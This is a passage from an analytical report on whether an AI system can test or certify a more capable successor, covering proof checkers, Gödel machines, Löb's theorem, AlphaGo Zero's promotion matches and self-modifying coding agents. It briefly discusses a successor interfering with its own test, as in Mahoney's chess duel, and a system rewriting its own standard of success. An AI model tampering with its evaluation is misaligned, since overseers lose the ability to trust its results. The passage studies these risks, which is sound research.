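The parent has to trust the checker instead of the successor's answers. In *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026), software that searched a proof checker's output for the word "VERIFIED" also counted "NOT VERIFIED" as success. The bug did no harm with valid proofs, and the researchers found it only because they deliberately submitted a false one. The checker in *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) has 9,921 lines, nearly twice the 5,352 lines of code it removes the need to trust, and an audit found that it accepted some wrong answers. Formal proofs about the checker can reduce this risk, and *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* and *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* both use them. The risk is greater in a self-improvement loop, because a loop that keeps whatever passes also keeps answers that pass because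 of a bug.

A checker also needs an exact statement of what counts as right, which is easy to get wrong even for simple tasks. If the parent checks only that a sorting program's output is in order, it will accept 1, 2, 2 as the sorted version of 3, 1, 2. It must also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, and *Lecture 11*, from a course on program checking, explains a quick way to do this. The parent compares $(x-3)(x-1)(x-2)$ with $(x-1)(x-2)(x-2)$ at a random value of $x$. At $x=5$ the results are 24 and 36, so the lists differ. No such test exists for a plan to reform a country's courts, because nobody can write down exactly what makes one correct.

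Other claims are exact but have no known short certificate, such as the claim that a chess move is the best one. Verifying a forced checkmate in three moves means checking about 900 lines if the opponent has about 30 legal replies each time. Verifying in the same way that a quiet pawn move leads to a win thirty moves later might mean checking $10^{44}$ lines. Mahoney's Wikipedia test avoids this difficulty by requiring a smaller program rather than the smallest. The parent can verify that a program is smaller by running it, comparing the output and counting the bits.

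An interactive proof could in principle settle the claim about the pawn move, but the prover would need exact results for the whole tree of possible games. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows that, under an extra assumption, every computation has a short certificate. A successor could then certify the result of an exhaustive search, but only after completing it. Such certificates also offer less protection because, as Goldreich and colleagues explain, they are secure only against a prover with limited computing power. A successor can therefore play chess far better than its parent and still be unable to prove that any of its quiet moves is the best.

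Finally, all these methods check single answers, not whole systems. A program checker must accept a program that is right on every input, but it may reject a correct answer from a program that is wrong on some other inputs, as most real candidates are. For some algebraic problems, if errors are rare, the parent can get around this by asking about several random inputs and working out the answer it wants from the replies. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (2015) shows that when at least one of two programs is always right, questioning both can settle some problems that probably have no program checker. This resembles a debate between two models, though it is a strong assumption that one of them never makes a mistake.

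A parent can also check every answer while the successor is in use, and Blum and Kannan suggested building checkers into software this way. Wrong answers would then rarely get through. But the parent would not know in advance how often the successor will find a right answer, or how well it will do on tasks that have no checker.

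## The case for proving a successor better before running it

A parent can sometimes find out how well a successor will do by reasoning about its design, without looking at any of its answers. Suppose the parent adds up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time, and a proposed successor computes $n(n+1)/2$ instead. The parent could compare the two on a million values of $n$ and still not be certain about the next one. Or it could write the numbers in a row, write them again underneath in reverse order, and notice that each of the $n$ columns adds up to $n+1$. The two rows together add up to $n(n+1)$, so each row adds up to $n(n+1)/2$, whatever $n$ is.

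The parent can also compare speeds by counting steps. Its own method takes $n-1$ additions and the formula takes three operations, so if all operations take equally long, the successor is faster whenever $n$ is more than 4. The parent has now certified the successor on infinitely many tasks, including sums too long for it ever to finish.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber first proposed it in 2003 and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel.

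The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, which need not be a good one, and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms, statements it takes to be true. These describe the machine's original code, how each instruction changes the computer's memory, and what its designers know about the environment. They also define its *utility*, a number that measures success over its whole lifetime. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a robot needs at least a litre of petrol an hour, has to find hidden depots, and earns reward in proportion to how long it survives.

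1. The searcher runs many short programs that can read the machine's memory, including its code. Each of them may write a proposed rewrite and build a proof about it, line by line. A new line must be an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines, or a record of something the machine has observed in its own memory.
2. The search goes on until a proof ends with a statement of the following form, where $U$ is the machine's utility and $t$ is a time in the near future:

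$$E[U \mid \text{switch to the rewrite at } t] \;>\; E[U \mid \text{carry on unchanged at } t].$$

3. If $t$ has not yet passed, the machine waits for it and hands control to the rewrite, which may replace everything in the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side includes whatever the machine would do if it carried on, such as finding a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concludes that every switch is "globally optimal", meaning it is better than waiting for an alternative. This is weaker than it sounds, because a much better rewrite does not count if the present machine would never have found it. The proof only has to show which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, which might be easy to justify without knowing how much utility it will bring.

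His best argument for proof is that some behaviour is impossible to test in time. The robot in his example can live for up to 100 years. Testing which of two programs would keep it going longer could take two lifetimes, and the robot has only one. A proof could show beforehand which program is better. It would also cover depots that the robot has never visited, just as the argument about sums covered values of $n$ that nobody had tried.

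However, a proof about the robot needs true axioms about the world. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, and consistent axioms can still be wrong about where the petrol is. The axioms don't have to give an exact map. They might specify only a large set of possible environments, which the machine can narrow down by observation, but someone has to supply that set. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also takes the axioms and the utility function as given from outside when it fits its own model of self-improvement to the Gödel machine. A proof therefore needs a premise about the future, as the chess club did when it relied on a match result.

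Finding the proof can also take far too long. Schmidhuber's initial search tries all possible proof-writing programs and gives more time to the shorter ones. If the program that works is 100 bits long, the search may take about $10^{30}$ times as long as running that program alone. Yampolskiy considers such an exhaustive search impractical, and later systems have replaced the proof with tests. Schmidhuber replies that the machine can start with any better method and can improve its searcher once it can prove that a change would help. Someone else could also supply the proof, so the parent would only have to check it.

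### Rice's theorem

Some improvements have no proof. *Rice's theorem* applies to properties that depend only on what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs 1. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

For any given gate, Moser and colleagues construct a candidate that defeats it. Suppose that a good program outputs 1 and the parent outputs 0. The candidate contains a copy of the parent's gate and runs it on the candidate's own code. If the gate accepts, the candidate outputs 0, so the gate has accepted something no better than the parent. If the gate rejects, the candidate outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. A gate that always either accepts or rejects must therefore make one of these mistakes. They show that the problem also affects gates that use random coin tosses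 and have a bounded error rate, and gates that only have to find one improvement in a list of proposals, even if they can read the code that generates the list.

A gate can still be sound despite the theorem. If it accepts only successors it can prove are better, it will reject this candidate and lose one improvement. Schmidhuber says that a Gödel machine ignores any rewrite whose value it can't establish. A parent can also limit itself to successors designed to be easy to analyse, such as the formula for sums, and Yampolskiy agrees that Rice's theorem is no obstacle for these. But the gate may reject nearly everything, as the strictest gate in the experiments by Gao and colleagues did.

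Capability, as this report defines it, also includes a time limit, which makes many questions decidable. No general method can determine whether a program will ever output 1, but anyone can find out whether it does so within a million steps by running it that long. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can be both sound and complete for a time-limited score if it also has a finite number of proposals to examine. Its guarantee covers only the time-limited score.

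### Can an agent certify general intelligence?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that recursive self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it relies on an agent certifying its own general intelligence or its successor's. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by nine conditions, including performing well on most tasks, learning from earlier ones and giving reliable estimates of confidence. All nine are relative to a stated family of tasks, a probability for each task, and a limit on time, memory and other resources. The paper concludes that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it meets these conditions.

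The resource limit undermines this conclusion. Rice's theorem is about programs that may run for ever, and Majumdar's proof treats an agent that exceeds its limit as a computation that never ends. But the tester can stop such an agent and record a failure. If the family contains only two tasks and a deterministic agent has an hour for each, the conditions cover a finite number of situations, and the tester can run the agent in all of them. Even with infinitely many tasks, the tester could run the agent on enough of them to cover 99.9 percent of the probability, and so know its success rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. This might take far too long, but sampling can reduce the time needed.

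Majumdar also requires a correct verdict on every possible agent, as Moser and colleagues do, but a parent needs correct verdicts only on enough of the candidates it receives. It also doesn't need to know whether a candidate meets all nine conditions, only whether the candidate is better than itself.

His point about the mix of tasks is stronger. If an agent is allowed to fail on 5 percent of tasks, moving slightly more than 5 percent of the probability onto a task it always fails will put it over that limit. He describes such shifts as arbitrarily small, but they have to be large enough to push the agent's failure rate past the limit. Any certificate of general ability therefore holds only for tasks in roughly the stated proportions.

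### Löb's theorem

A successor that itself uses proofs presents a different difficulty. Suppose the parent reasons in a formal system $T$, and the successor will take an action only if it finds a proof in $T$ that the action is safe. The parent can't predict which action the successor will take, because the successor is better at finding proofs. The parent would like to argue that whatever action the successor takes will have been proven safe, and is therefore safe.

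The last step of the parent's argument needs $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, where $\Box\varphi$ means "$T$ proves $\varphi$" and $\varphi$ is the claim that a particular action is safe. By *Löb's theorem* (1955), $T$ proves this implication only if $T$ also proves $\varphi$, even though the implication looks harmless to anyone who trusts $T$.

To see why, suppose that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. Logicians can construct a sentence $\psi$ that refers to itself, so that $T$ proves

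$$\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \to \varphi).$$

The rest takes four steps.

1. Suppose $T$ proves $\psi$. Then it also proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, which is equivalent to $\psi$. It can confirm its own proof of $\psi$, so it proves $\Box\psi$ as well. Putting these together, it proves $\varphi$. This reasoning can take place inside $T$, so $T$ proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$.
2. By the original assumption, $\Box\varphi$ implies $\varphi$. So $T$ proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$.
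3. That statement is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ has now proved $\psi$.
4. Since $T$ has proved $\psi$, it can prove $\Box\psi$. By step 2, it therefore proves $\varphi$.

If the parent could prove the trust statement for every action, it could therefore prove that every action is safe, including driving the robot off a cliff. If its system is consistent and can prove that some action is unsafe, this is impossible. The parent can prove the trust statement only for actions that $T$ already proves safe. This is the closest result in logic to Mahoney's claim that only an equal can test a successor, though "proves" here means that a proof exists, and the parent might need a million years to find it.

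One way around the problem is for the successor to submit each proof to the parent, which checks it before the successor acts. A valid proof in $T$ lets the parent conclude $\varphi$ without the general trust statement. This works as long as the parent is present and the action can wait, but not if the successor is going to replace the parent.

The parent can also reason in a stronger system, $T$ plus the assumption that whatever $T$ proves is true. It can then trust a successor that uses $T$. That successor can't trust another that uses $T$, so it has to choose one with a weaker system. If the first parent has 100 such assumptions, each about the system formed by adding the previous ones to $T$, it can start a line of 100 successors, each with one assumption fewer than the last. The successors could keep getting faster while their proof systems got weaker.

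A third approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they can express sentences like $\psi$. It offers two alternative logics that avoid the inconsistency while keeping a defensible account of knowledge and belief.

### Trust without prediction

A weak chess player can be confident that a grandmaster will beat her without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. If she could predict them all, she could play just as well. *Vingean reflection*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is this kind of reasoning about one's own successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), crediting Fallenstein and Soares, describes it as trusting a future self to apply its intelligence to one's goals without predicting exactly what it will do. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence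 with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists it among the problems of designing highly reliable agents.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with the same goals, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Löb's theorem blocks the obvious design, in which each agent approves the next because it trusts anything provable in their shared formal system.

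An agent that instead trusts its successors without proof can also fail. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes, and its successor takes over the next morning. If the agent trusts its successor to make sure the button gets pressed, it can leave the job until tomorrow. The successor and every agent after it can reason the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Yampolskiy lists this *procrastination paradox* as an obstacle to self-improvement, because a system might always find it just as good to make a change later.

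A deadline, or a penalty for each day's delay, removes this version of the paradox. Schmidhuber also describes a variant of the Gödel machine that switches when it can prove that the rewrite is at least as good as carrying on. If switching now and switching later are equally good, that machine switches now. Neither solution establishes when an agent is justified in trusting a successor's reasoning in general.

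*Embedded Agency* reports that the results so far cover only limited kinds of agents, such as *satisficers*, which accept any outcome above a set threshold. A satisficing parent has to show only that its successor will stay above the threshold, whereas recursive self-improvement requires showing that the successor is better. Even a complete theory of tiling might not provide a way to show improvement, because a successor can keep its parent's goals and standards of proof without being any more capable.

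### When certification implies superiority

Alexander's *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) comes closest to proving that a parent must surpass the successor it certifies. It measures intelligence using *ordinals*, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, $\omega$, comes after all the whole numbers and is followed by $\omega+1$, $\omega+2$ and so on. Computer programs can stand for ordinals. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, and a program that prints other programs of this kind stands for the smallest ordinal above all of theirs. For example, a program that prints programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for $\omega$. Alexander measures an agent's intelligence by how high an ordinal it can reach using only programs that it knows stand for ordinals.

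Suppose a parent knows its child's complete code and also knows that the child is truthful, meaning that everything the child knows is true. The parent can write a program that works out every ordinal the child would name and prints the child's programs for them. Since the child is truthful, each of those programs really does stand for an ordinal, so the parent's program stands for one too, and it is larger than all of the child's. The parent can name an ordinal that the child can't, so it ranks higher on Alexander's measure. The parent doesn't have to run the child's code to know this.

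A descending sequence of ordinals always ends. A sequence starting at $\omega$, for example, must next step down to a finite number, perhaps a billion, and after that at most a billion steps remain. So no endless line of parents can each build the next agent alone while knowing its code and its truthfulness. Alexander compares this with the Knight-Darwin law in biology, according to which no line of organisms can fertilise itself for ever. He adds that two parents could avoid the result by each writing part of the child's code and keeping that part secret from the other. If they trust each other, they can trust the child, although neither knows all of its code.

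The proof is about idealised agents that know every consequence of what they know, however long it would take to work out, and its measure ignores speed. Alexander accepts that the child might be faster and better at solving practical problems, and that an agent could be good at solving problems but poor at naming ordinals. A child that solves in an hour what takes its parent a century would be far more capable in this report's sense, even if it ranked below its parent on the ordinal scale.

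The parent in the theorem also knows much more about its successor than most parents need to. It knows that the successor will never be wrong about anything, including claims about infinite objects that have no practical use. A parent that proves only that its successor will add numbers correctly, or factor them faster, has not shown that the successor is truthful in general, so the theorem does not imply that the parent ranks higher than its successor.

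## The case for letting the environment decide

A farmer can find out whether a new kind of wheat yields more than her old one without knowing any genetics. She sows both and weighs the harvests. She needs a goal (more grain), a way to observe the result (scales) and enough plots to average out chance differences in soil and weather. If the yields of plots sown with the same wheat have a standard deviation of 10 percent, and the new kind yields 5 percent more on average, she needs about 32 plots of each for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

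A parent could evaluate its successor in the same way, by letting both systems act and measuring what happens. It would not need to know the right answers, follow a certificate or prove anything about the successor's design. On this view, Mahoney was wrong to look for the necessary intelligence in the parent, because a trial produces its result without anyone having to work it out.

### Knowledge that a system can check for itself

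Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from rewards by trial and error. In *Self Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), he argued that an AI system can build and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. If the system can't tell whether it is working properly, people have to find and correct its mistakes, so it can't grow beyond what they can monitor and understand.

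Sutton's main example is chess. Many early chess programs used handwritten rules about which moves to make in which kinds of positions. There were too many kinds of positions, the rules interfered with one another, and the programs needed constant repair. Programs that searched ahead did better. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could check for itself whether a move led to a good position by following the move's consequences. But people had tuned the formula it used to score positions, and it could not assess that formula. The backgammon program TD-Gammon could assess and improve its own scoring formula, which Sutton considers one of its major strengths.

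The principle is too strong as a general law, because language models have absorbed much correct knowledge from human writing without testing it. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that imitation can make a system competent in many human abilities. Their argument concerns progress beyond that level. Developers often train a system on what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates a proposed action without seeing its consequences. The system then can't discover a strategy that is better than the expert realises, because the expert will mark it down.

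Silver and Sutton would replace these ratings with *grounded* rewards, which measure an action's effects. A person can still supply the reward. In one of their examples, someone eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty, whereas a rating would come from an expert judging the recipe in advance. The eater doesn't need to know how to bake, so she can rank two bakers who are both far better than she is.

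Some of their other examples depend more on human ability. They suggest exam results as a reward for a system that teaches Spanish, but an examiner who knows Spanish has to mark the exams. A stronger example is a system that designs materials and receives a measurement of their tensile strength. A machine can pull on a sample until it breaks, and nobody has to understand why one sample lasted longer than another.

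This also gives a possible answer to Mahoney's question about how humanity could test for an intelligence greater than its own. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained only on expert answers from the past. With answers from 5,000 years ago, it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and with answers from 300 years ago, in terms of Newton's mechanics. No panel of experts from either period could have judged quantum mechanics correctly. People moved past each way of thinking by making predictions and testing them with experiments, which did not require a judge more intelligent than the physicists.

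The parent still needs a goal. Silver and Sutton propose that a user state one, such as getting fitter, and that a neural network turn it into a combination of measurements, such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's later satisfaction would help correct the combination. The user still decides what counts as better, but she no longer has to judge how to achieve it.

### Promotion by match

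As in chess, anyone who knows the rules of Go can determine the result of a finished game. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind used this fact to train AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started from random play. DeepMind (2017) describes the program as its own teacher. In each iteration, the best version so far played 25,000 games against itself, and a neural network learned from them to predict good moves and the eventual winner. Every 1,000 training steps produced a candidate for a new best version.

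The candidate then played 400 games against the current best. If it won more than 55 percent of them, it took over and generated the next games for training. The threshold was meant to prevent promotion by luck. Two equal players each win half of their games on average, and over 400 independent games the winning share has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{400}} = 0.025,$$

or 2.5 percentage points. A share of 55 percent is therefore two standard errors above even.

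The *Elo* scale, which chess players use for ratings, gives another way to express the threshold. If a player wins a share $p$ of games without draws, her rating is higher than her opponent's by

$$400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For $p=0.55$, this is about 35 points. The table gives the chance that a candidate wins at least 221 of the 400 games.

| Candidate's true chance of winning a game | Difference in Elo points | Chance of promotion |
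|---|---|---|
| 48% | −14 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0 | 2% |
| 52% | +14 | 11% |
| 55% | +35 | 48% |
| 60% | +70 | 98% |

So about one in 50 candidates that are only as strong as the current player passes. This does little harm, because replacing a player with an equal one changes nothing, and a slightly worse candidate hardly ever passes. The rule more often makes the opposite mistake, rejecting about nine in ten candidates that would win 52 percent of their games on average. But AlphaGo Zero kept training a rejected network and tested it again later, so several small gains could add up to one large enough to pass.

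The number of games does not have to be fixed in advance. The program in *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019) stopped each match as soon as a 95 percent confidence interval for the challenger's winning share lay entirely above or below one half. If the interval became narrower than 10 percentage points and still included one half, the old player stayed. Under this rule, six straight wins are enough for promotion, while a match between equals can last about 400 games. Checking after every game gives a lucky run more chances to end the match, so the true confidence is less than 95 percent, as the paper acknowledges.

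None of these calculations requires knowing how to play Go well. The gate has to apply the rules, identify the winner of each game and count up to 221 wins. *Self taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*, a news story from the time, reported that after 40 days of training AlphaGo Zero had found plays unknown to human players. The same counting procedure worked both at that level and at the start of training, when both players moved at random.

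A match against the parent doesn't test whether the candidate can also beat earlier versions. Suppose B usually beats A, C usually beats B, and A usually beats C, as in rock, paper, scissors. A loop that starts with A could promote B, then C, and then A again, with each one beating the version it replaces. David Silver, who led the project, said at a briefing that self-taught programs often beat their predecessor but forget how to beat earlier versions. The parent can guard against this by keeping old versions and making the candidate play them too.

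DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, had no promotion matches. It kept a single network, updated it continually and always used the latest version to generate games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). AlphaZero won by 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The two programs differed in other ways, so the result doesn't establish that promotion matches were useless, but AlphaZero evidently reached a very high level without them.

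In the notation of the first section, AlphaZero set every $A_t$ to 1. This worked because game results had already shaped each change. Training adjusted the network towards the moves its search preferred and towards more accurate predictions of who would win. A parent can skip the final test if its method of making changes already produces improvements on average.

### The duel

Nine years before AlphaGo Zero, Mahoney considered something very similar to a promotion match. In his message of 20 June 2008, an agent makes a randomly modified copy of itself, and the two play chess after agreeing that the loser will die. He expected the survivor to play very well after many rounds.

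One of his objections was that, because the changes are random, the child may not respect the agreement. For example, it might kill its opponent after losing its queen. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because separate code applied the rules, and the networks could only choose moves. The parent's ability to test its successor therefore depends on preventing the successor from interfering with the test.

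Mahoney added that even with honest players, the agents might eventually solve chess completely, reaching an evaluation ceiling where no further improvement would be possible. He considered replacing chess with tests that can be made harder, but his objection about choosing hard problems applied to them.

Mahoney's last version of the duel does not require hard problems. The agents make up problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the $x$ for which $A + x = B$, and again play to the death. He granted that the winner would arguably be a little more intelligent than the loser on average. But he believed that random changes usually make a child less intelligent, and that the test would not detect intelligence well enough to compensate.

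This is a question about quantities. Suppose nine children in ten are 100 Elo points weaker than their parent, and the tenth is 100 points stronger. The stronger player wins 64 percent of games. If a single game determines who survives, the average change per round is

$$0.9\times 0.36\times(-100) + 0.1\times 0.64\times 100 = -26 \text{ points}.$$

The line gets worse, as Mahoney feared, even though the better player usually wins. But the players could play more games before either one dies. With 21 games, a weaker child wins the majority about 9 percent of the time and a stronger one about 91 percent, and the average change becomes slightly positive. With 400 games and AlphaGo Zero's threshold, almost every stronger child survives and almost no weaker one does, so the line gains about 10 points per child.

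Mahoney's objection is therefore correct for a weak test. Repeating the test can overcome it, but only if some children are improvements and the better player has some advantage in each game.

### Whose verdict it is

Mahoney required the parent to have "sole authority" over which of its children are fit. In the duel, however, the outcome of the game determines whether parent or child survives, and the parent does not assess the child. He still offered the duel as a possible model of recursive self-improvement, so he can't have meant to exclude every result that the parent could not work out for itself.

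An agent can have authority over a decision without knowing all the relevant facts beforehand. A judge who orders a blood test still decides the case, even though she couldn't have predicted the result or analysed the blood herself. Similarly, a parent that chooses the goal, arranges the trial and acts on the result would have authority over its successors, even though it couldn't foresee which would win.

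AlphaGo Zero did not have this authority. Its engineers chose the goal of winning at Go and wrote the 55 percent rule, and no version of the program could change either. In that respect it resembled the genetic algorithms that Mahoney excluded for using an external scoring function. If his question is whether a system can improve by a standard entirely its own, relying on an outside verdict replaces it with an easier question.

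But he also claimed that testing a more intelligent agent takes an equally intelligent one, and the outside verdict does count against that claim. A procedure that counts wins could not beat either player at Go, yet it ranked them correctly most of the time. A defender could reply that choosing Go as the test was what required intelligence. The engineers did have to choose it, but none of them could play at the level it could measure.

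Go is still a favourable case, because it has exact rules and a definite end, and the programs could play as many games as the available computing power allowed. A general-purpose self-improving system would have to get its results from less clearly defined tasks.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Programming is one such task, although its most common tests still have clear verdicts. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system, is named partly after Schmidhuber's machine but uses trials instead of proofs. It consists of a growing archive of coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and repair software. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) describes how it works.

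1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children. An agent that solves 50 percent of its tasks is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves 20 percent, if both have the same number of children.
2. In most cases, it picks one of the tasks that the parent failed. A separate language model reads the record of the attempt and proposes a general improvement to the agent.
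3. The parent carries out the proposal by editing its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 or 60 more, and the strongest agents attempt 200 in the runs on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from software projects.

In the main run, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 percent. With 200 tasks, a score of 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so luck on a single test can't explain most of the rise. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the system's score rose from about 14 to 30.7 percent.

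Unlike in Mahoney's duel, a parent in the archive survives even if its child does better. It can later have other children, which is useful when a promising line turns out to be a dead end. In another run, the system had no archive and always edited the latest agent that worked. It started at 20 percent and never got above 23.3 percent in 80 iterations. Like AlphaZero, it accepted its changes without comparing scores, but its changes were not reliable enough for this to succeed.

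He examined the edits to find out where the improvement had come from. The system had usually picked one of the parent's failed tasks at random. If the record of that failure had guided the edit, the child should have been more likely to solve that task than the parent's other failed tasks. Of the 145 children that He could check, 12 solved the chosen task, compared with about 16 expected if the choice had made no difference. The test would probably have detected an advantage of eight percentage points or more.

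The edits also did little good on average. A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run fixed about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. But selection can produce progress even when the average change is useless. If each edit is equally likely to add or remove six points, a perfect gate will accept only the good ones and gain an average of three points per attempt. He simulated the system with edits whose average effect was zero and whose variation matched the logs. The highest score in the simulated main runs had a median of 51 percent, close to the real 50 percent.

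He took the simulation's settings from the same logs, so the match can't rule out other explanations, but it does show that selection could have been enough. The parent may have had little idea which changes would help, and the test results may have determined which ones were kept. Recursive self-improvement is usually pictured differently, as a clever parent designing a cleverer child.

The system's growing ability did seem to help it produce working children. When agents edited themselves on SWE-bench, the share of attempts that succeeded rose from 43 percent in the first half of the run to 55 percent in the second. When the original agent did all the editing, the share fell from 42 to 23 percent. The results showed no sign, however, that agents with better scores made more valuable edits.

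The results also provide less evidence about testing beyond human ability than the Go results do. Although the agents didn't need to know the answers, SWE-bench uses software tests that people wrote for bugs they had already fixed.

### Changing the way of improving

The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its agents but not the instructions for proposing improvements, which its designers wrote. Hyperagents, a 2026 extension of the system, can rewrite those instructions too. Suwandi (2026) reports in *AI That Evolves Its Own Evolution* that the extension's score on Polyglot rose from 14.0 to 26.7 percent, a somewhat smaller gain than the original system's, but that it also made progress on tasks outside programming.

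One of these tasks was to write reward functions for training a robot to raise its body as high as possible. The score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.348 for a reward function that people had designed. The best reward functions nearly always made the robot jump instead of just standing tall. The system needed only a measure of how well the robot had done. On another task, predicting which research papers a conference would accept, the score rose from zero to 0.710. Part of this gain came from learning to give answers in the required format, which the first agent could not do. The predictions were also scored against an answer key, the conference's past decisions.

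The most relevant experiment tested whether the system had become better at improving agents. The researchers took an improver that had developed on paper reviewing and robotics and gave it a new task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Over 50 rounds, it produced an agent that scored 0.630 higher than the starting one. The original improver made no progress on the same task. This is close to the clean test of self-improvement ability that the first section described, and a parent could run it without understanding why the new improver was better.

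Hyperagents could not change how the system evaluated agents or picked parents. The researchers kept these parts fixed so that the system couldn't redefine what counted as better. Suwandi mentions early experiments in which the system could change parent selection and did about as well, but a system that rewrites its own standard of success would face the difficulty that de Garis raised.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, selects algorithms by their results. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and further proposals build on the versions that scored well. Suwandi classifies this evolutionary loop as fixed too. AlphaEvolve's users have to supply an evaluator but don't need to know what a better algorithm would look like.

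Speed is perhaps the easiest thing to evaluate this way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives its models code that trains a small language model and asks them to make it run faster. The company reports a speed-up of about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. Nobody had to know how to write the faster code to measure these gains, because a clock can time any program.

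The evaluator must also check that the faster program still does the same job, since a program could save time by skipping the training. It can train a model with each version and compare the results, which does not require understanding the new code. Faster training code could also speed up work on the next successor, so measuring its speed is of some direct use to a self-improving system.

### Feedback beyond accept or reject

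A test can also help the parent decide what to try next. In the clearest case, Lu's program-repair experiment, examples of each program's mistake cut the average number of checks from 1,094 to 10.42.

Each program combined eight yes-or-no inputs through seven gates, and each gate could be one of three types, so there were $3^7 = 2{,}187$ possible programs. A bare rejection rules out only one of them. If each example of a mistake ruled out half of the remaining programs, about 11 examples would be enough, because $2^{11} = 2{,}048$. The slowest search took 35 checks.

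The feedback did not affect which problems the search could solve. Given enough checks, both methods found a correct program for all 2,187 targets. Lu contrasts this with a search that could change only the four gates nearest the inputs, which could solve only 81 targets, however informative the feedback was.

A smaller program with four inputs illustrates why. Suppose the target is to output 1 if the first two inputs are both 1 or the last two are both 1. The program has one gate for the first two inputs, one for the last two, and a final gate that combines their outputs. The final gate is an AND, which the search can't change, but each of the other two can be AND, OR or XOR (which outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1). On the input 1, 1, 0, 0 the target is 1. But the gate for the last two inputs outputs 0 whichever type it is, so the final AND also outputs 0. The parent could learn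 from this example that its program was wrong, but no permitted change would fix it. Similarly, a parent that can recognise a better successor will never build one if its methods of modification can't produce it.

Lu's search could also draw every logical conclusion from each example, because it had a complete list of possible programs and could work out what each would do. An agent that reads the record of a failed programming task has no such list, so it has to guess which part of its own code or instructions caused the failure. The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits suggest that this guess may often be of little use.

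He therefore ran controlled experiments in which small language models revised their own written instructions. In the first, the model saw one question it had got wrong and the correct answer. With the revised instructions, it solved that question in 14 of 27 cases, nearly twice as many as expected by chance, but its accuracy over all 180 questions fell by 19 points on average. The revisions often changed a line about the length and format of answers, so the model ran out of space or gave its answer in a form the scoring program did not accept.

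Revisions made without any example did even worse, losing about 35 points on average. So the feedback was useful, but the parent still needed to test the result before accepting it. The model did better when its instructions contained deliberately planted faulty rules, which gave many failures a common cause. In that setting, it gained 5.4 points on average after seeing a failure.

A second study prevented the model from changing the format instructions and measured accuracy on new questions. The large losses disappeared. One model, Qwen3-4B, corrected its answer to a failed question 20 percentage points more often when it saw that failure than when it saw another of the same kind. A second model had an advantage of about 7 points, which could have been chance, and an agent that wrote programs with a set of tools had none.

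One of the planted rules told the model to write numbers as words. The model obeyed, answered "five" where the scoring program expected "5", and was told that the answer had failed. In half of the 12 such cases, it concluded that it had not followed the rule. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

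## Whether setting the tests takes the intelligence being tested

A parent that can check answers still has to decide which questions to ask. Mahoney raised this problem with his own proposal to use problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. He wrote that there are no provably hard problems, only problems that many people have failed to solve. Whoever solves one is therefore only slightly more intelligent than the group that failed, but a self-improving system has to keep improving beyond that group. Even a proof that a problem is hard in general wouldn't identify which cases are hard. For example, no method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, but for many programs the answer is easy to prove. Mahoney concluded that picking out the hard cases takes as much intelligence as solving them.

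His first claim is too broad. Mathematicians have proved that, as the board gets larger, the time needed to work out who wins from a given chess position grows faster than any fixed power of the board's size. But nobody has such a proof for factoring, subset-sum or any other problem in NP, so the claim holds for most of the tests he had in mind.

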